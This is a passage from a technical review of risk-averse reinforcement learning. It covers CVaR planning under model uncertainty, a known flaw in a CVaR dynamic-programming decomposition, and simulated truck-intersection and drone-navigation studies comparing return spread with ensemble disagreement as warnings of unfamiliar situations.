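Designers can instead choose directly which models the agent should guard against, as the credal planner's designers did with an explicit set of crash probabilities. They can also put a probability distribution on the models and apply the risk measure to it. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the posterior distribution over transition models. The resulting caution fades as the agent gathers data, as a response to model ignorance should, roughly with the inverse square root of the number of visits.

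*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) addresses distribution shift, meaning differences between the training environment and the one the agent encounters later. At each step, the method considers several altered versions of the recorded transition. It averages over random outcomes within each version and applies a risk measure only across the versions. This separates randomness in outcomes from uncertainty about the model, which a single risk measure over pooled outcomes does not do.

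The method creates altered versions of each recorded change in state by scaling every component up or down by a random percentage, to a maximum of 20%. If a robot's leg moved 10 centimetres, it moves between 8 and 12 in the altered versions. The method samples five versions and gives the worst a weight of about 0.46 instead of 0.2, and the best only 0.06. By Theorem 1, this is equivalent to planning against an adversary who reweights the distribution over models. The adversary still can't add models to that distribution, but the designers have chosen which models it contains.

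Queeney and Benosman trained policies on five simulated control tasks with a limit on total safety cost, then tested them under varied physics. The table shows how often the policies stayed within the limit, and their safety cost relative to that of a standard safe-learning method.

| Training method | Within the safety limit | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 |
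| Altered transitions, plain average over versions | 74% | 0.67 |
| Altered transitions, risk-averse over versions | 80% | 0.51 |
| Random physics, varying the parameters used in the test | 76% | 0.72 |
| Random physics, varying other parameters | 55% | 1.02 |
| Adversary that sometimes takes over the agent's actions | 82% | 0.48 |

Most of the improvement came from including altered models, which raised the share from 51% to 74%. Risk-aversion added another 6 percentage points. The choice of alterations also made a large difference to training on random physics, where varying the wrong parameter gave a result close to the standard method's. Anticipating the right errors therefore matters more than the risk measure.

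The designers' choice has gaps too. The method scales observed changes, so a component that didn't change in the recorded step doesn't change in any altered version. For example, if a parked car never moves in training, it doesn't pull out in any altered version. Queeney and Benosman list the dependence on the chosen distribution and risk measure as a limitation. Their limit also applies to expected cost, not to the worst episodes.

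### Planners that miss their own target

So far we have assumed that the agent's policy has the nominal CVaR that its planner computes. This assumption can be false for a widely used family of algorithms.

Static CVaR is awkward to optimise step by step, because the best action may depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level to the state. At every step, an imagined adversary divides the tail among the possible next states, and each next state gets a new risk level to match its share. The agent picks the best action for its current level. They claimed that the result would approach the optimum as the grid of risk levels became finer.

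Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the algorithm can overstate the best achievable CVaR, however fine the grid. In their counterexample, an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. In the second, the return is always 10. At α = 0.5, the sure option has a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of episodes return 0, and the gamble has a CVaR of −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the algorithm outputs 4.

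The error arises because the algorithm lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the adversary divides the tail, while a real policy has to commit without seeing the division. In the algorithm, if the adversary puts the whole tail in the first state, the agent switches to the gamble, whose mean is 40. The adversary therefore does best by putting only 60% there, which gives a value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. But if a real policy commits to the sure option, the adversary can put the whole tail in the first state and reduce the value to 0. The two actions also have equal value in the algorithm at the 60% division, so it may return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

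This also breaks the robustness guarantee. Making every episode start in the first state only doubles that state's starting probability, which α = 0.5 allows. The sure option's mean return is then 0, below the 4 that the planner reported. Chow and colleagues' Proposition 1 is unaffected, since it concerns the policy's actual CVaR, but their optimality claims for the algorithm are wrong. Hau and colleagues list several later methods that contain the same error, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The same decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for eight years.

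Godbout and Durand proved that the reported value is never lower than the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The error appears when the worst reweighting of whole episodes would require a risk level at which the policy would have acted differently. They also disproved the claim that the method yields one policy for every risk level. When a third action is added to the example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same current risk level, but each requires a different action. They recommend training a policy for the specific risk level a user wants.

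An older approach, which adds the reward collected so far to the state instead of the risk level, remains sound. It uses the formula from the proof above, in which CVaR is the maximum of q − (1/α) E_P[(q − Z)₊] over all q. For a fixed q this involves only an ordinary average, which a planner can optimise step by step. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga et al., 2026) improves the approach by giving the agent feedback at every step instead of only at the end, and bounds the error from rounding the running total. The paper also cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that common methods based on distributional critics learn a policy that is optimal for neither static nor dynamic CVaR.

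Anyone who wants to rely on a nominal CVaR can check it with little compute by running the finished policy in the nominal model several thousand times and averaging the worst fraction α of the returns. In Hau and colleagues' example, that check would give about 0 or −14, depending on the action, and show that the reported 4 is wrong.

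## A truck at a blocked-view intersection, tested at unfamiliar speeds

Running a policy in its nominal model tests it only in situations that the model produces. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) used a traffic simulator to test how agents cope with other situations. The agents measured outcome randomness and model ignorance separately.

### The truck and its rewards

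The agent drives a 12-metre truck towards an intersection where it has to give way. It starts 200 metres away, with a target speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h). Obstacles hide part of the crossing road, so a car can come into view at any time until the truck is close. The agent also can't tell whether a visible car will turn right or go straight on. Once a second it chooses to go, cruise or stop.

The truck earns 10 points for crossing and loses 10 for a collision or a near miss. Waiting has no direct penalty, but rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per second, so at the start of the episode a crossing after 16 seconds is worth about 4.4 points and one after 24 seconds about 2.9. The episode ends when the truck has crossed, hits a car or runs out of time after 100 seconds.

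The simulated cars would normally brake for a truck that pulled out in front of them. Hoel and colleagues switched off this braking to make the differences between agents clearer, so the collision rates are useful for comparing agents but don't estimate how often collisions would happen on a real road.

### Quantiles, random priors and a combination

The first agent has a distributional critic that takes the situation, an action and a number τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the τ-quantile of the return. The average output over all τ is the mean return, and the average over τ from 0 to α is the CVaR. The variance of the outputs is the return spread.

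The second agent is an ensemble of ten networks that predict only the mean return. Each new experience has a 50% chance of entering each network's training data, and the variance of the ten predictions measures their disagreement. Different data alone may not produce enough disagreement. In a task where the agent has never received a reward, for example, all ten networks might learn to predict zero everywhere, even for situations they have never met. Osband and colleagues solved this by pairing each network with a second one that has random weights and never changes, called a prior:

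Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a)

Here p_k is the fixed prior, f_k is the part that learns, and β sets the scale of the prior. Training adjusts f_k until the sum of f_k and the scaled prior fits the data. If the right value in a familiar situation is 5 and two scaled priors output 3 and −2, the two trained parts learn 2 and 7, and both sums are 5. In an unfamiliar situation, the priors output arbitrary numbers that the trained parts have not learned to cancel, so the sums differ. Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise, but there is no such proof for deep networks.

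The third agent combines the two ideas in ten quantile networks, each with its own prior. It measures randomness by the variance of the averaged quantiles, and ignorance by the variance of the ten networks' mean returns.

A threshold on either measure can trigger a backup policy. If the variance for the chosen action is too high, the truck stops before the intersection. If it is too late to stop there, the truck follows the agent's original choice, because stopping in the middle of the intersection could cause more collisions.

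### Results in familiar traffic

Hoel and colleagues trained every agent for 3 million steps with five random seeds and tested them on the same 1,000 episodes. They began with sparse traffic, with a car entering the simulation every ten seconds on average. The quantile agent that maximised the mean return drove through at full speed unless it saw a car. It collided in 10.8% of episodes and took 15.8 seconds on average to cross. Training the agent at α = 0.5 cut collisions to 0.1% and lengthened the average crossing to 24.0 seconds. This cautious agent slowed down before the hidden stretch because the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s.

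In an example with a hidden car approaching, both the mean-maximiser and the tail-averse agent predicted a small chance of a negative return. With these rewards, speeding through is the better choice on average, earning roughly 3.4 points per episode compared with 2.9 for the slow approach, ignoring near misses. Tail-aversion worked very well in these favourable conditions, where the agent had experienced many collisions in training and the test traffic followed the same pattern.

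In the dense-traffic test, a car entered every two seconds and the obstacles stood further from the intersection. The thresholds in the table are standard deviations.

| Agent | Setting | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network predicting the mean | No threshold | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Return quantiles | α = 1 (the mean) | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Return quantiles | α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
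| Return quantiles | α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Return quantiles | α = 1, return-spread threshold 2.0 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Ensemble with priors | No threshold | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Combination | No threshold | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Combination | Return-spread threshold 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Combination | Return-spread threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Combination | Return-spread threshold 1.5, disagreement threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

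With a return-spread threshold of 2.0, the quantile agent had the same collision rate as with training at α = 0.1, and its crossings were about six seconds shorter. Designers can also adjust the threshold after training, while each new α requires another training run. But a threshold is useful only where a safe backup exists, such as stopping the truck at a line, and many tasks have no equivalent.

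The last three rows give the best evidence for measuring both uncertainties. Tightening the return-spread threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 removed the remaining collisions but added 24 seconds to the average crossing. Adding a disagreement threshold instead also removed them and added less than two seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that the networks still disagreed about some dangerous situations because those situations were so rare in training. However, the improvement is only about three episodes in a thousand, and a policy with a true collision rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a collision.

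### Lowering α after training

In *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll (2019) trained an agent to maximise the mean return, then had it choose the action with the highest CVaR at α = 0.7 while driving. This avoided retraining for each α. Their simulated car turned at a T-junction where the other drivers in each episode were either all passive or all aggressive, and the agent couldn't observe which. Across four turning scenarios with 10,000 test runs each, choosing by CVaR instead of mean return cut the average collision rate from 1.68% to 0.70% and lengthened the mean crossing time from 5.2 to 6.2 seconds.

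Hoel and colleagues object that the learned distribution describes the returns of an agent that maximises the mean at every later step, which the risk-averse agent no longer does. In the first step of their two-step counterexample, the agent can quit with 0 points, or take 1 point and continue. In the second, it can stop, or accept a gamble that wins 4 or loses 2 with equal probability. An agent that maximises the mean continues and gambles, for a total of 5 or −1. At α = 0.5, the best plan is to take the point and decline the gamble, which returns 1 every time. But an agent that switches to α = 0.5 after training still evaluates "continue" as 5 or −1. The CVaR of that is −1, so the agent quits at once with 0, even though it would have declined the gamble at the second step.

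For α between 0.5 and 1, the CVaR of continuing under the old distribution is

(0.5 × (−1) + (α − 0.5) × 5) / α = (5α − 3) / α

which is negative when α is below 0.6. The CVaR of the gamble on its own is (4α − 3)/α, which is negative below 0.75. With α between these values, the agent continues and then correctly declines. The 0.7 that Bernhard and colleagues used falls in this range, but that is a coincidence of the example's rewards and doesn't vindicate their method. They had themselves warned that their agent's decisions might be inconsistent over time. They accepted this because it let them adjust α to the traffic while driving. Their lower collision rate is still a valid measurement, but it comes without a guarantee that lowering α will help elsewhere. Retraining doesn't provide one either, given Lim and Malik's result on distributional critics.

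Bernhard and colleagues also ran a version in which every other driver was aggressive and followed fixed rules, so the outcomes were no longer random. Acting on the CVaR still reduced collisions, from 2.10% to 1.18%. They attribute the spread in predicted returns here entirely to the model's own errors, such as those caused by too little exploration. This is evidence that the spread can sometimes reflect ignorance. If a network can't distinguish a gap that is just wide enough from one slightly too narrow, it may predict a mixture of success and collision for both, and CVaR favours waiting. But the test episodes came from the same distribution as the training episodes, so the result doesn't show whether CVaR reduces collisions in unfamiliar traffic.

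### Crossing cars at 25 m/s

No car exceeded 15 m/s during training in the truck experiment. In a separate test of the ensemble with priors and the combined agent, Hoel and colleagues gradually raised the maximum speed of the crossing cars to 25 m/s (90 km/h). The truck started near the intersection at 7 m/s with a clear view, so that hidden cars wouldn't affect the result.

Without a threshold on disagreement, collisions increased with the speed of the cars, reaching several per cent of episodes for the ensemble. A strict enough threshold brought collisions close to zero but caused more timeouts, in which the truck failed to cross within 100 seconds. In one episode, a car approached at 23 m/s and the variance of the ten predictions for "go" was 57.8. The truck pulled out and hit the car when there was no threshold, but stopped when the threshold was 4, which corresponds to a variance of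 16.

Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which includes this study, adds an example from a simulated highway. Agents trained in traffic moving at 15 to 35 m/s came upon a car that had stopped after an accident. The agent with a single network braked too late to avoid a collision. The ensemble's members disagreed strongly early on, and its backup policy of full braking stopped the vehicle in time.

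The intersection test favoured the backup policy because the truck needs only about 8 metres to stop at 7 m/s. At 15 m/s it would need 37.5 metres, and a fast car might come into view when the truck was already too close to the intersection to stop. The backup policy would then keep the decision that had triggered the alarm.

The speed of each visible car is also one of the networks' inputs, so a car at 23 m/s looks different from anything in the training data. Other changes would be harder to detect. In one dense-traffic episode, the agent predicted that a slow-moving car would turn, as such cars usually had in training. If drivers in another town slowed down without turning, the inputs would still resemble the training data, and the networks could all make the same wrong prediction.

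Hoel and colleagues did not test the return-spread threshold or the agents trained with a lower α at the unfamiliar speeds. Their study shows that disagreement worked as an alarm there, but not that return spread would have failed. A distributional critic's predictions might happen to be wide for a car at 23 m/s, even though its training doesn't ensure this. A truck trained at α = 0.1 might also have waited long enough to avoid some of the collisions. The comparison would have taken little extra work, because the combined agent already computes both measures at every step. It matters because other researchers have used return spread as an alarm for unfamiliar situations.

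### Ensemble size and prior scale

The disagreement alarm works only if the networks differ enough on unfamiliar inputs. Hoel and colleagues kept the threshold at 2 and varied the number of networks (3, 10 or 30) and the prior scale β (0, 100, 300 or 1,000). If either was too small, the predictions stayed close together and the alarm missed dangerous situations. The collision rates for these runs are plotted on a scale that extends to 20%, while the standard ensemble had a collision rate of about 6% even without a threshold. The weaker ensembles therefore probably chose worse actions at unfamiliar speeds, as well as missing the danger.

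This problem is hard to detect from performance in familiar traffic. Without a threshold, the ensemble's collision rate stayed between 1.5% and 3.0% at every β tested. Crossings were fastest with β = 0, which removes the priors. They averaged 29.4 seconds, compared with 38.0 at the standard setting of 300. A developer who cared mainly about speed might therefore choose the version that is worst at detecting unfamiliar situations. When β is very large, the trained part cannot easily cancel the prior. At β = 1,000, the average crossing took 44.6 seconds.

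The right values for β and for both thresholds depend on the size of the rewards, so designers can't simply copy them to another task. They need to test the alarm on situations left out of training, as Hoel and colleagues did with speed. A good result for fast cars doesn't prove that the alarm will detect a cyclist or a flooded road with the same settings. The extra networks also take time to train. On a desktop computer, the single network took 12 hours, the quantile agent 24, the ensemble 72 and the combination 96.

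### Later intersection studies

Hoel and colleagues left tests on real vehicles for later work. In his thesis, Hoel adds that these methods cannot guarantee safety on their own, and assumes a separate safety layer checks every decision. Tram also applies deep reinforcement learning to simulated intersections in *Learning When To Drive in Uncertain Scenarios*.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed the approach further in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, again in simulation. They criticise threshold-triggered backup policies because the right threshold varies between scenarios and someone has to choose it by hand. Their agent uses five quantile networks with random priors and maximises CVaR at level 0.25. It adds the variance within the predicted tails to the networks' disagreement about CVaR. The square root of this total determines how strictly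 a safety filter corrects the car's steering and acceleration. The filter allows more freedom when the uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, and tightens twice as steeply above the 97.5th. Percentiles adapt to the scale of the rewards, but the designers still have to choose them.

In a dense left-turn test, one version of this system had collisions or other violations in 7.9% of episodes, compared with 15.5% without the filter. A filter of fixed strictness reduced violations to 3.4%, but the car got stuck in 88% of episodes. Adjusting the filter was clearly useful, but because the system adds the two uncertainties together, the comparison doesn't show which one was responsible. In the clearest unfamiliar case, a single episode, three crashed cars blocked the junction. The combined uncertainty rose sharply, and the car slowed and crept around them.

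Li and colleagues also found that increasing the ensemble from three networks to five improved driving, as measured by success rate, reward and violations, while seven or ten brought no consistent gain. In the truck experiment, such ordinary driving results gave little indication of whether the ensemble would recognise an unfamiliar situation. Five networks may therefore be enough to drive well but too few to detect such situations reliably.

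## Return spread used as a warning of unfamiliar situations

The truck experiment left open whether return spread would have flagged the fast cars as disagreement did. At least one robot already uses return spread to adjust its caution in flight. *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) describes ART-IQN, a controller that makes a 27.5-gram quadcopter more cautious when the bad half of its predicted returns widens and bolder when it narrows.

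The drone has to reach a goal in a cluttered room without a map. It receives its position and its distance to the goal, but it detects obstacles only with four laser beams at right angles to one another, each with a range of 4 metres. It can't see anything between the beams. The drone earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 25 for a collision and 0.1 for every tenth of a second.

### How the drone sets its caution

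ART-IQN has a single distributional critic, of the same general kind as the truck's quantile agent. Each training episode uses a random CVaR level α, so the critic learns from both bold and timid flying. In flight, the drone takes the action with the highest CVaR at its current α. It then measures the spread in the lower half of the returns predicted for that action:

RTV = (2/N) × [(q₁ − q_med)² + (q₂ − q_med)² + … + (q_med − q_med)²]

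Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the lowest of N predicted quantiles, and q_med is the median. Right-truncated variance (RTV) is the mean squared distance of the lower quantiles from the median, so it excludes the spread of returns above the median.

After each step, the controller adjusts two weights by half the change in RTV since the previous step, and the weights determine α. Successive changes add up, so only the total change since the start matters. With the paper's settings, the rule simplifies to

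α_t = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(RTV_t − RTV₀ − c))

where RTV₀ is the reference value at the start and c sets the initial α. With c = 4, the drone starts at α = 0.98, close to maximising the mean. If RTV rises by 4, α falls to 0.55, and if it rises by 8, α falls to 0.12.

The rule therefore responds to changes in spread. If the controller uses its first reading as the reference, a drone that takes off in a strange place with wide predictions won't become cautious unless they widen further. In the flight that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the drone starts at α = 1, "since it does not know the environment yet". An alarm for model ignorance would instead make the drone start cautiously for that same reason.

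Liu and colleagues call their signal "intrinsic uncertainty", attribute it to randomness and partial observability, and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty. They write that intrinsic uncertainty is "independent of the agent's knowledge about the task", and they don't claim that their signal warns of unfamiliar situations. In this report's terms, ART-IQN adapts to outcome randomness, including the randomness that comes from having only four laser beams.

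### Flights through clutter

In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested each agent in 100 random layouts with 2, 6 or 12 obstacles. With 12 obstacles, an agent that maximised the mean collided in 41% of runs. Fixing α at 0.1 reduced collisions to 17%, but successful flights took 18.5 seconds on average instead of 8.1. ART-IQN collided in 15% of runs and took 11.8 seconds. Training had also used up to 12 obstacles, so these layouts were new but of the same kind as those in training.

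The team then flew the real drone among artificial trees, boards and cylinders. ART-IQN completed all 15 flights, while the mean-maximiser crashed in 5 of 15. The drone with α fixed at 0.1 also completed all 15, so the adaptive signal made each flight roughly two to four seconds faster but not measurably safer than constant caution did.

These flights did involve some distribution shift. The simulator treats the drone as a point that carries out velocity commands instantly. Zango and Lan (2026) warn in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* that standard simulators often miss the physics of such small aircraft, and that policies that do well in simulation can fail in reality. A slow motor or a gust never affected a simulated return, so the critic could not learn the spread it causes. Both cautious drones coped with whatever differences they met, perhaps because keeping a distance from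 obstacles leaves room for several kinds of error.

Only one test used a shape the team thought was rare in training, a U-shaped obstacle placed in front of the drone. Every agent, including ART-IQN, got stuck in its corner. Liu and colleagues suggest adding similar shapes to the training environment. They don't report how RTV changed in the corner, which would have been the interesting measurement. The drone may have detected nothing unusual, or it may have become very cautious and stayed stuck.

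### Two later methods in the same simulator

Later researchers have compared ART-IQN with methods that respond to model ignorance. In *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) object that ART-IQN doesn't separate ignorance from the return distribution. Their method trains several distributional critics and applies CVaR across the critics' mean predicted returns. It is risk-neutral within each critic, so it is averse to possible errors in its estimates but not to randomness in outcomes.

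It chooses α for each state and action by looking back at how much the measured risk changed from one update to the next and picking the value that would have kept the total change smallest, with a little random perturbation. Strong disagreement among the critics doesn't automatically make it cautious. In the drone task, it began training with little caution, to explore, and became more cautious later, when the critics' disagreement was large.

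Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) returned to a single critic in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. During training, their agent chooses actions by weighting the predicted quantiles at random, and the weights gradually become equal. After training, it considers every weighting within a small distance of equal weights and picks the action whose worst weighted average is best.

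The table shows results from the drone simulator. Runs that ended neither at the goal nor in a collision ran out of time.

| Test | Caution | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 12 obstacles | α = 1 (the mean) | 57% | 41% |
| Original study, 12 obstacles | ART-IQN | 70% | 15% |
| DRL-ORA study, 12 obstacles | α = 1 (the mean) | 52% | 25% |
| DRL-ORA study, 12 obstacles | ART-IQN | 54% | 25% |
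| DRL-ORA study, 12 obstacles | DRL-ORA | 64% | 28% |
| Preference study, up to 11 obstacles | Best fixed level (α = 0.5) | 70% | 6% |
| Preference study, up to 11 obstacles | ART-IQN's rule | 69% | 6% |
| Preference study, up to 11 obstacles | Preference-augmented | 84% | 7% |

The large safety gain from ART-IQN in the original study doesn't reappear in either retest. In the study by Wu and colleagues, ART-IQN collided exactly as often as the mean-maximiser at the highest density, and more often at the two lower ones (9% against 4%, and 15% against 10%). DRL-ORA reached the goal more often than ART-IQN mainly because it ran out of time less often (8% of runs against 21%). It collided slightly more often, although the difference of three percentage points could easily be chance. The comparison favours DRL-ORA as a navigator, but it provides no evidence that responding to ignorance prevented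 crashes.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a small surface vessel among obstacles and eddies that its sensors couldn't detect. More caution led to many more collisions, which included leaving the permitted area. With their own critic in the hardest setting, the vessel collided in 18.0% of runs when it chose by the mean, 26.7% under ART-IQN's rule, and 90.7% with a fixed α of 0.25, which made it strongly averse to the predicted tail. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CVaR discards too much of the predicted distribution. Hoel and colleagues' objection to lowering α after training probably applies too, since this critic had ended up learning the returns of a vessel that maximises the mean.

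The preference-augmented rule did best in that setting, with collisions in 13.3% of runs, but it is barely risk-averse. For a small permitted distance ρ, the worst weighted average is approximately the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. With the paper's settings, the amount subtracted is 0.1 standard deviations for the vessel and 0.014 for the drone. Like CVaR, the rule can't protect against an outcome that the critic leaves out.

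None of these studies tested whether its signal could distinguish familiar situations from unfamiliar ones. An earlier paper that explicitly raised the concern has the same gap. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) complain that navigation algorithms do little to ensure safety when the models used in training are inaccurate. Their agent takes the desired level of risk as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. They tested it in 50 new layouts from the same generator as the training layouts, and in two runs per agent in a real office. They didn't introduce any controlled error into the model. The office certainly differed from the simulation, but they didn't test a risk-neutral distributional agent there for comparison, so the runs can't show that risk-aversion helped the agent cope with the difference.

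### Quantiles beyond the data

A critic's quantiles are extrapolations outside its training data, so their spread there may widen, narrow or stay the same. The drone's formula can therefore give a false alarm in a familiar place and fail to flag an unfamiliar one.

Consider first a doorway that the drone has passed 50,000 times. One time in ten the door is closed, and the detour lowers the return from 40 to 30. With ten quantiles, the critic correctly predicts one value of 30 and nine of 40, so

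RTV = (2/10) × (30 − 40)² = 20

This is far more than enough to push α to its minimum. Some caution may be sensible, because the door really is unpredictable. But the warning of unfamiliarity is false, and another 50,000 passes wouldn't remove it.

Now suppose that no training flight was ever more than 7 metres from its goal, and a user sends the drone to a goal 9 metres away. ART-IQN's critic uses ReLU units, which make a network's output follow straight lines far from its data. Suppose the predictions change with distance like this, with the quantiles in between following the same pattern:

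| Distance to goal | 10% quantile | Median | Gap | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 36 | 44 | 8 | Yes |
| 7 m | 38 | 42 | 4 | Yes |
| 9 m | 40 | 40 | 0 | No |
| 11 m | 42 | 38 | −4 | No |

At 9 metres, the drone predicts a return of exactly 40 with no spread. This is the most confident prediction in the table, so the alarm would not go off even if a glass wall were in the way. At 11 metres the lines have crossed, so the supposedly bad outcome is better than the median. RTV squares the differences, so it returns to its value at 7 metres and looks normal. If the lines had diverged instead, the drone would have given the right warning at 9 metres, but only by luck.

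The response to a warning can fail for the same reason. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the agent's risk level according to how familiar the agent is with its environment. According to Wu and colleagues, it estimates how often the agent has visited a state from the error of a separate network trained to imitate a fixed random one. Because this signal doesn't depend on predicted returns, a closed door wouldn't trigger it after 50,000 passes. But the agent responds by giving more weight to the worst predicted quantiles, which are extrapolations in an unfamiliar state. At 11 metres in the table, lowering α would make the flight look more attractive. The truck's response was better in this respect, because stopping before the intersection doesn't rely on the critic's predictions.

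### How ignorance leaks into the spread

Return spread is not completely blind to ignorance. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that ignorance contaminates it. Let θ stand for the parameters of a critic, and suppose that many settings of θ are plausible in the light of the data. Each setting gives a list of quantiles qᵢ with mean q̄. The spread of a single critic, averaged over the plausible settings, is

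E_θ[Var_i(qᵢ)] = Var_i(E_θ[qᵢ]) + E_i[Var_θ(qᵢ − q̄)]

The first term on the right is their measure of outcome randomness, the variance of the averaged quantiles. The second term comes from ignorance and is never negative, so a single critic overstates randomness on average. This overstatement is the best theoretical argument for using spread as a warning of unfamiliar situations.

The second term contains qᵢ − q̄, however, so it measures only uncertainty about the shape of the distribution. If the plausible critics disagree about how good a situation is but agree about its shape, their ignorance adds nothing to the spread. Two small examples, with two quantiles per critic, show the difference:

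| Case | Critic A predicts | Critic B predicts | Spread of A | Spread of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different means | 30 and 50 | 10 and 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Same mean, different shapes | 38 and 42 | 20 and 60 | 4 | 400 |

In the first case, each critic has a spread of 100, so the average spread is also 100, even though their means differ by 20 points. In the second, the average spread is 202, of which 81 comes from model ignorance. But someone who has trained only critic A sees a spread of 4 and gets no warning.

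Measuring disagreement requires at least two critics. Clements and colleagues estimate ignorance as half the mean squared difference between the two critics' matching quantiles, which gives 200 in the first case and 162 in the second. Comparing only the critics' means, as the truck's combined agent did, would detect the disagreement in the first case but miss it in the second, where both means are 40. They estimate outcome randomness as the covariance of the two lists of quantiles, and they prove that both estimates are correct on average if the critics are independent draws from the plausible settings.

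One test of the distinction between random outcomes and model ignorance used a grid with a cliff. The short route runs along the ledge, where wind blows the agent off with probability 5%, and has a mean return of 4.8. The safe route always returns 4. Two agents penalised outcome randomness equally, but one estimated it from the spread of a single critic and the other from the covariance of two. Both learned to take the safe route. Over 30 training runs, the agent with the single critic took longer to find it and fell more often while learning. Early in training, ignorance probably inflated that agent's estimate of risk on the safe route as well, which would make the two routes harder to tell apart.

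The estimates from two critics also have limits. If both critics overestimate every quantile in the same way, their estimates match but are both wrong. Clements and colleagues found that networks with only 10 units per layer gave poor estimates because their outputs were strongly correlated, while networks with 100 did much better. When a critic learns from its own predictions for the next state, the method Clements and colleagues used measures only uncertainty about that one-step target, so a familiar step into an unfamiliar region can look safe.

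### Treating noise as doubt

Osband and colleagues prove that confusing a return distribution with uncertainty about the mean can reduce an agent's reward even when the agent has nothing left to learn. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second always gives 1 − ε, where ε is between 0 and ½. The agent knows all this, so it should always take the second action.

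It chooses by Thompson sampling, a method of exploration that draws one value for each action from the agent's beliefs about the action's mean, and takes the action with the higher draw. Here the means are known to be 0.5 and 1 − ε, so the agent always takes the second action and loses nothing. Now suppose that it draws from the return distributions by mistake. Half of its draws for the first action are 1, which is higher than 1 − ε. It therefore takes the worse action half the time, and each time loses ½ − ε on average. This is their Lemma 5, which puts the expected loss over T choices at no less than

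½ (½ − ε) T

With ε = 0.1, the agent loses 0.2 points per choice, or 200 over a thousand choices. The loss rate never falls, because the agent keeps exploring what it has already learned.

The lemma concerns exploration, but using return spread as an alarm would lead to the same mistake. The first action has a variance of 0.25, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.1 would flag it as unfamiliar forever. Osband and colleagues add that using a measure of ignorance in place of return spread can be equally damaging. Someone certain that the first action pays 0.5 on average still needs to know that it often pays nothing, if getting nothing would be a disaster.

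A similar effect appears with trained networks. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) compared agents that sampled from their predicted outcomes with agents that sampled from their beliefs. The three standard control tasks were balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft. Agents that sampled from predicted outcomes learned less efficiently, and earned less reward when the researchers disturbed the environment after training.

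### Detection scores

The direct way to test an alarm is to measure how well it separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Charpentier and colleagues ran this test on the same control tasks. They trained agents with four methods of estimating ignorance, and then replaced everything the agents observed with random noise. This ought to be an easy case, since the inputs no longer have anything to do with the task. The results were:

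| Method | How it estimates ignorance | Detection of random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of one network and compares the predictions | Poor |
| Ensemble | Compares separately trained networks | Poor |
| Deep kernel learning | Measures how far a state lies from learned reference points | Very good |
| Evidential network | Estimates how densely the training data cover similar states | Very good |

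The two successful methods measure distance from the training data more or less directly. Deep kernel learning doesn't separate ignorance from randomness, so an alarm can work without separating them if its value rises with distance from the data. A distributional critic lacks this property. Charpentier and colleagues scored only estimates of ignorance, so their test provides no AUC for return spread.

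The poor result for ensembles counts against simply replacing spread with disagreement. An experiment by Osband and colleagues suggests an explanation. They fitted small networks to eleven points on a line, ten with a value of 0 and the last with a value of 5. Networks that differed only in their random initial weights fitted the data exactly and agreed almost everywhere, even far outside the data. Giving each network a different sample of the points produced disagreement on the side of the point with a value of 5, but almost none on the other side, where every recorded value was 0. Adding fixed random priors solved the problem. The truck's ensemble had such priors and recognised the fast cars, whereas Charpentier and colleagues trained their networks independently without them. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the priors made the difference.

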